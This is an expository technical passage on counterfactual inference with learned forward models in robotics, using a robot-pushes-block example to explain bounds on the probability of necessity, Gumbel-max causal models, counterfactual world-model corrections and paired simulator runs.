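Now suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to push a block, so nothing hidden affects its choice. The block sits on a table that sometimes shakes. It moves with probability 0.7 if pushed and 0.4 if not, and the forward model has learned both numbers exactly. In one trial, the robot pushes and the block moves. Would the block have moved without the push?

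We answer this kind of question by abduction, action and prediction, the procedure that gave the counterfactual for the mover with slipping wheels. Let $f(x,u)$ be the outcome when the cause is $x$ and the background noise is $u$. After observing $x$ and $y$, the probability that the alternative $x'$ would have led to $y'$ is

$$P(Y_{x'} = y' \mid x, y) = \sum_u P(u \mid x, y)\;\mathbb{1}\big[f(x',u) = y'\big].$$

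Here $P(u \mid x, y)$ is the abduction step, and $f(x',u)$ carries out the action and prediction steps with the same noise.

A forward model can't do this by itself. If its input is that the robot didn't push, it predicts that the block stays put with probability 0.6. That is correct for a new trial, in which the table may or may not shake. But the block moved in the trial we are asking about, which is evidence about whether the table was shaking then, and the prediction doesn't take that into account. Using 0.6 for the old trial amounts to assuming that the outcomes with and without a push are independent.

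### How far the data narrow the answer

The quantity we want is the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur:

$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = 0 \mid X = 1, Y = 1).$$

Here $X = 1$ means that the robot pushed, $x'$ means that it didn't, and $Y = 1$ means that the block moved. If nothing confounds the cause and the outcome, the data restrict this probability to

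$$\frac{\max[0,\ P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)} \ \le\ PN\ \le\ \frac{\min[P(y \mid x),\ 1 - P(y \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)},$$

where $y$ means that the block moved and $x$ that the robot pushed. For the block, the lower bound is $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$ and the upper bound is $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$.

To see where these numbers come from, let $q$ be the share of trials in which the block would move whether or not the robot pushed. The block would move only with a push in a share $0.7 - q$ of trials, only without a push in $0.4 - q$, and in neither case in the remaining $q - 0.1$. None of these shares can be negative, so $q$ must lie between 0.1 and 0.4. The probability of necessity is $(0.7 - q)/0.7$, so it must lie between 0.43 and 0.86.

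Two physical scenarios give the two ends of the range. In both, the table shakes in 40% of trials, and an unpushed block moves whenever the table shakes and never otherwise.

- **Weak pushes.** If the table shakes, the block moves whether or not the robot pushes. If the table is still, a push moves the block half of the time.
- **Pinning pushes.** If the table is still, a push always moves the block. If the table shakes, a push holds the block in place three times out of four.

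| Share of trials in which the block | Weak pushes | Pinning pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Moves with or without a push | 40% | 10% |
| Moves only if pushed | 30% | 60% |
| Moves only if not pushed | 0% | 30% |
| Never moves | 30% | 0% |
| **Moves when pushed (first two rows)** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Moves when not pushed (first and third rows)** | **40%** | **40%** |
| **Probability of necessity** | **0.43** | **0.86** |

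A recording of pushes and movements, however long, has the same probability under both stories. But in one, most of the pushed blocks that moved would have moved without the push, while in the other, most would have stayed still.

This ambiguity limits every test that only compares predictions with and without a push. NCII, for example, would compute $\log 0.7 - \log 0.4 \approx 0.56$ for each trial in which a pushed block moved. That is below its usual threshold of 1, so NCII would label none of these trials as interactions. With a threshold of 0.5, it would label all of them. Out of 1,000 pushed blocks, about 700 would move, and between 300 and 600 of those movements would have depended on the push. Neither threshold can separate those movements from the rest, because the recorded trials are identical.

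American courts have faced the same problem with diseases that have several possible causes. Tian and Pearl note that courts often require an exposure to at least double the risk before they hold someone responsible. Without confounding, an exposure that more than doubles the risk has a probability of necessity above one half. But the rule can also reject claims that are probably true. For example, pushing fails the rule because it raises the chance of movement by a factor of only 1.75, but its probability of necessity could be 0.86.

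*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) showed that measuring more of the background can narrow the range. Suppose a sensor records whether the table shook. In both stories, a pushed block that moved on a still table would not have moved without the push, and one that moved on a shaking table would have moved anyway. The same formula now gives exactly 1 for the first case and 0 for the second. We can also tell from the data which story is true, because pushes on a still table succeed half of the time in one story and always in the other.

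Confounded recordings can also help when combined with an experiment. Suppose the coin-toss trials give 0.7 and 0.4 as before, but the robot's usual controller reacts to something unrecorded. It pushes in half of its trials, and the block moves in 90% of the trials with a push and 20% of those without. Tian and Pearl's bounds for combined data put the probability of necessity for the controller's pushes between 0.33 and 0.44. The range is narrower because whether the controller pushes gives information about the hidden conditions.

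The block has only two possible outcomes. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends such bounds to causes and outcomes with more than two values, but the ambiguity remains.

### Gumbel-max models

Many researchers get a single answer by assuming a particular structural causal model. A popular choice is the Gumbel-max model from Oberst and Sontag's *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). They wanted to help doctors review a proposed treatment policy by finding the recorded patients whose outcomes it would have changed most. They demonstrated the method on simulated sepsis cases.

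They begin with an example that has four possible next states.

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The environment could choose a state by laying the states end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability, and picking a random point $u$. If we observe state 2, $u$ must lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, the same $u$ falls in state 3 if the states are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, but in state 4 if they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3, and no data can reveal which order the environment uses.

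Suppose state 2 was observed, and the alternative action makes state 3 less likely but leaves state 2 as likely as before. A counterfactual that moves from state 2 to state 3 then seems wrong. Oberst and Sontag rule out such cases with a condition called counterfactual stability. Let $p_k$ and $p'_k$ be the probabilities of state $k$ under the observed and alternative actions. An observed state $i$ may change to state $j$ only if $p'_j/p_j > p'_i/p_i$, meaning the alternative action makes $j$ more likely relative to $i$.

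Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It picks the next state by

$$S' = \arg\max_j\,(\log p_j + g_j),$$

where each $g_j$ is an independent draw from a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. State $j$ then wins with probability exactly $p_j$. For a counterfactual, we draw noise values that are consistent with the observed winner, replace each $p_j$ with $p'_j$, and see which state wins now. In the example, this gives state 2 with probability 0.77 and state 4 with probability 0.23.

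For the block, the Gumbel-max model gives 0.43, the lower bound. Oberst and Sontag prove that with two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, the assumption that a cause which makes an outcome more likely overall never prevents it in an individual case. Here, that means a push never stops a block that would otherwise have moved. The assumption holds in the story with weak pushes but not in the one with pinning pushes, where the Gumbel-max answer is half the true value.

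Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't test such assumptions. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) criticizes later work for adopting the Gumbel-max model by default, because the model's counterfactuals may be inaccurate and explanations built on them unreliable. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), for instance, adopts the model to avoid having several possible answers. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows how to use it when several agents share responsibility, so blame assigned that way also depends on the Gumbel-max assumption. Monotonicity is particularly doubtful for robots, because grippers and obstacles often stop things that would otherwise have moved.

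The alternative is to report the whole range of possible answers. According to the 2025 paper, the exact range is often very wide without further assumptions, and sometimes runs from 0 to 1.

Errors in the estimated probabilities widen the range further. If the block's two probabilities were each uncertain by 0.05, the Gumbel-max answer could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.53, and the range without any assumption would be 0.31 to 1. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) derives bounds on Gumbel-max counterfactuals when the transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. More data would narrow those intervals, but it can't establish whether the Gumbel-max model is right.

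### Reusing the surprise in an observed outcome

*Counterfactual World Models* uses a different assumption, which comes from physics. "World model" is another name for a forward model. The method takes an ordinary forward model $\mu$, which predicts the average next state, and corrects it with what actually happened:

$$\hat{s}'(a') = s' + \mu(s,a') - \mu(s,a),$$

where $a$ is the action taken, $s'$ is the observed next state, and $a'$ is the alternative action. Suppose a boat heads east, and the model predicts that it will end up 10 metres to the east. A hidden current also carries it 2 metres north. For a northward heading, the model alone predicts 10 metres north, and the correction adds the 2 metres of drift to give 12.

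The correction is exact if the disturbance shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the action, and the paper proves that no other rule is exact in every world of this kind. In general, its average squared error is the variance of the individual action effect, $\Delta = s'(a') - s'(a)$, across disturbances. The paper therefore measures the interaction between action and disturbance by

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)}{\operatorname{Var}(s'(a'))}.$$

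If $\rho$ is 0, the correction is perfect. If $\rho$ is above 1, it does worse than the best prediction that ignores the observed outcome.

If the action and the disturbance act as separate smooth forces, $\rho$ shrinks roughly with the square of the time step, provided the disturbance affects the outcome immediately. Over a short step, each force has little time to change the state in which the other acts. Smoothness alone isn't enough. Suppose a worn motor delivers 80% of the commanded movement on average but only 50% today. A command of −1 moves a cart by −0.5, while the model predicted −0.8. For a command of +1, the method adds the difference of 0.3 to the model's prediction of 0.8 and gets 1.1. The true answer is 0.5, so the correction increases the error from 0.3 to 0.6.

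The researchers tested the method on images from seven simulators with hidden disturbances, using existing image networks and forward models trained only on recorded transitions. They measured how much of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes each model explained. On four simulators, including a robot hand and a container of liquid, the plain forward models explained 38% to 46%, and the corrected models explained 86% to 96%. Even the true simulator explained only about 50% without information about the disturbance. For an underwater vehicle, the corrected models needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90% to 94%.

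Two planners also searched for an action that would have reached a goal in an event that had already happened. The planner that used the corrected model found one in 35% to 69% of events, compared with 14% to 23% for the planner that had the true simulator but didn't know the outcome.

The method failed at contacts. In a task where a disc may or may not touch a block, the corrected predictions of the block's velocity explained between −44% and 6% of the variance, even with exact averages from the simulator. (A negative figure means the predictions were worse than always predicting the overall average.) Predictions that ignored the observed outcome explained 20% to 39%. This seriously limits the method's use for finding actual causes, because whether a robot touched a block is the typical question. The correction also doesn't suit yes-or-no outcomes, because it can give values other than 0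 or 1. For the pushed block that moved, it gives $1 + 0.4 - 0.7 = 0.7$.

### What logs can and can't reveal

Before using the correction on a real system, one would want to know $\rho$. Ordinary logs can only show that it is at least some value. The variance of the individual effect satisfies

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta) \ \ge\ \Big(\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(s'(a'))} - \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(s'(a))}\Big)^2,$$

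and both quantities on the right can be estimated from logs. If outcomes are more spread out under one action than another, the disturbance must interact with the action. The converse is false, as the worn motor shows.

| Commands compared | Spread of outcomes | Smallest $\rho$ this bound allows | True $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Three times as large under 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| −1 and 1 | Equal | 0 | 4 |

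The interaction is visible in the logs when the commands are 1 and 3, but not when they are −1 and 1, because the spreads are then equal, as they would be if the motor just added a random offset to each command. With an offset, $\rho$ is 0 and the correction is perfect, but for the worn motor $\rho$ is 4. So we can detect a large interaction from logs, but we can't confirm from logs alone that an interaction is small. That requires a simulator, knowledge of how the disturbance enters, or trials that repeat the same disturbance with different actions.

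A more powerful network doesn't solve this problem. Some generative models turn random noise into a next state by a reversible calculation. Running such a model backwards to recover the noise behind an observed outcome, then forwards with another action, mimics abduction, action and prediction. However, *Counterfactual World Models* proves that relabelling the noise separately for each action can change the counterfactuals without changing any prediction about the data. A perfect fit to the data therefore doesn't show that the recovered noise means the same thing under both actions.

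*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a model for robot manipulation that infers the noise and hidden properties such as mass and friction, then reuses them under each candidate action. The robot is also meant to avoid changing its plan when the change would probably make things worse in the same situation. The data don't determine that probability of harm either. If we want the block to move, the chance that a push prevents it from moving is 0 with weak pushes and 30% with pinning pushes.

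To make the inferred situation independent of the action, Yang and colleagues add a "round-trip" penalty. The model predicts the outcome of another action, infers the situation back from that prediction, and must then recover the original outcome. This can catch inconsistent models, but a model that passes can still be wrong. Their proof that data can't determine counterfactuals uses two models. In the first, both actions lead to outcome $U$. In the second, one action leads to $U$ and the other to $-U$. Both models pass the round trip perfectly, since changing the sign twice restores the original value. The paper describes planned experiments but reports no results, so we don't know how well the model works in practice.

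### When the wrong counterfactual does no harm

An agent that only needs to improve its policy can tolerate this ambiguity. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) compares each observed attempt with imagined attempts that use other actions but the same noise. Subtracting the imagined returns removes much of the luck that the attempts share. The paper proves that the resulting policy updates are correct on average under any causal model that matches the transition probabilities, provided the model's counterfactuals are computed exactly. In both stories about the block, pushing raises the chance of movement by 0.3 on average, and the policy depends on that average, so choosing the wrong story affects only how noisy the updates are.

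Kim and colleagues tested this on Chrome's dinosaur game, where the player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. They trained an image-generating model on recorded play and ran it backwards to recover the noise. Agents trained with its counterfactuals hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with newly imagined futures. The 7.9% figure varied by 14 percentage points between runs, so a few failed runs may explain much of the difference.

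The game also allows a partial check of the counterfactuals. Obstacles appear regardless of what the dinosaur does, so a correct counterfactual has to keep them. Obstacles in the counterfactuals differed from the recorded ones about a quarter as much as obstacles in newly imagined futures did. This is good evidence for the counterfactuals in this game, but in most environments nobody knows in advance what should stay the same.

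### Paired runs with shared noise

A simulator can provide the missing information directly. Yang and colleagues plan to copy the simulator at a recorded state and run a different action with the same random seed, the number that determines all of its random draws. For the block, each pair of runs would show what happens with and without a push. Among the pairs in which the block moved when pushed, it would stay put without the push in 43% under weak pushes and 86% under pinning pushes. A few dozen such pairs would distinguish weak pushes from pinning pushes, which no number of unpaired trials could do. Sharing the seed would also make deleting an object and rerunning the step a fair test in environments with randomness.

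Two runs with the same seed don't always have the same noise, though. If a push makes the simulator draw one extra random number, every later draw shifts by one place, so the two runs have different disturbances. To prevent this, the program has to give each source of noise its own random numbers.

The pairs also reflect only the simulator's causal model. Suppose two programs each draw $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and move a pushed block if $u < 0.7$. The first moves an unpushed block if $u < 0.4$, and the second does so if $u > 0.6$. Both programs match the recorded probabilities, but paired runs give a probability of necessity of 0.43 with the first and 0.86 with the second. The result applies to a real table only if $u$ represents a physical factor, such as the shaking, and the simulator models that factor's effects correctly.

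On a real robot, paired trials are possible when the disturbance lasts long enough to try two actions. A worn motor is still worn a minute later, so an experimenter can return the cart to its starting point and give the other command. If the table shakes for only a moment, the experimenter can't recreate that moment to test the other command.
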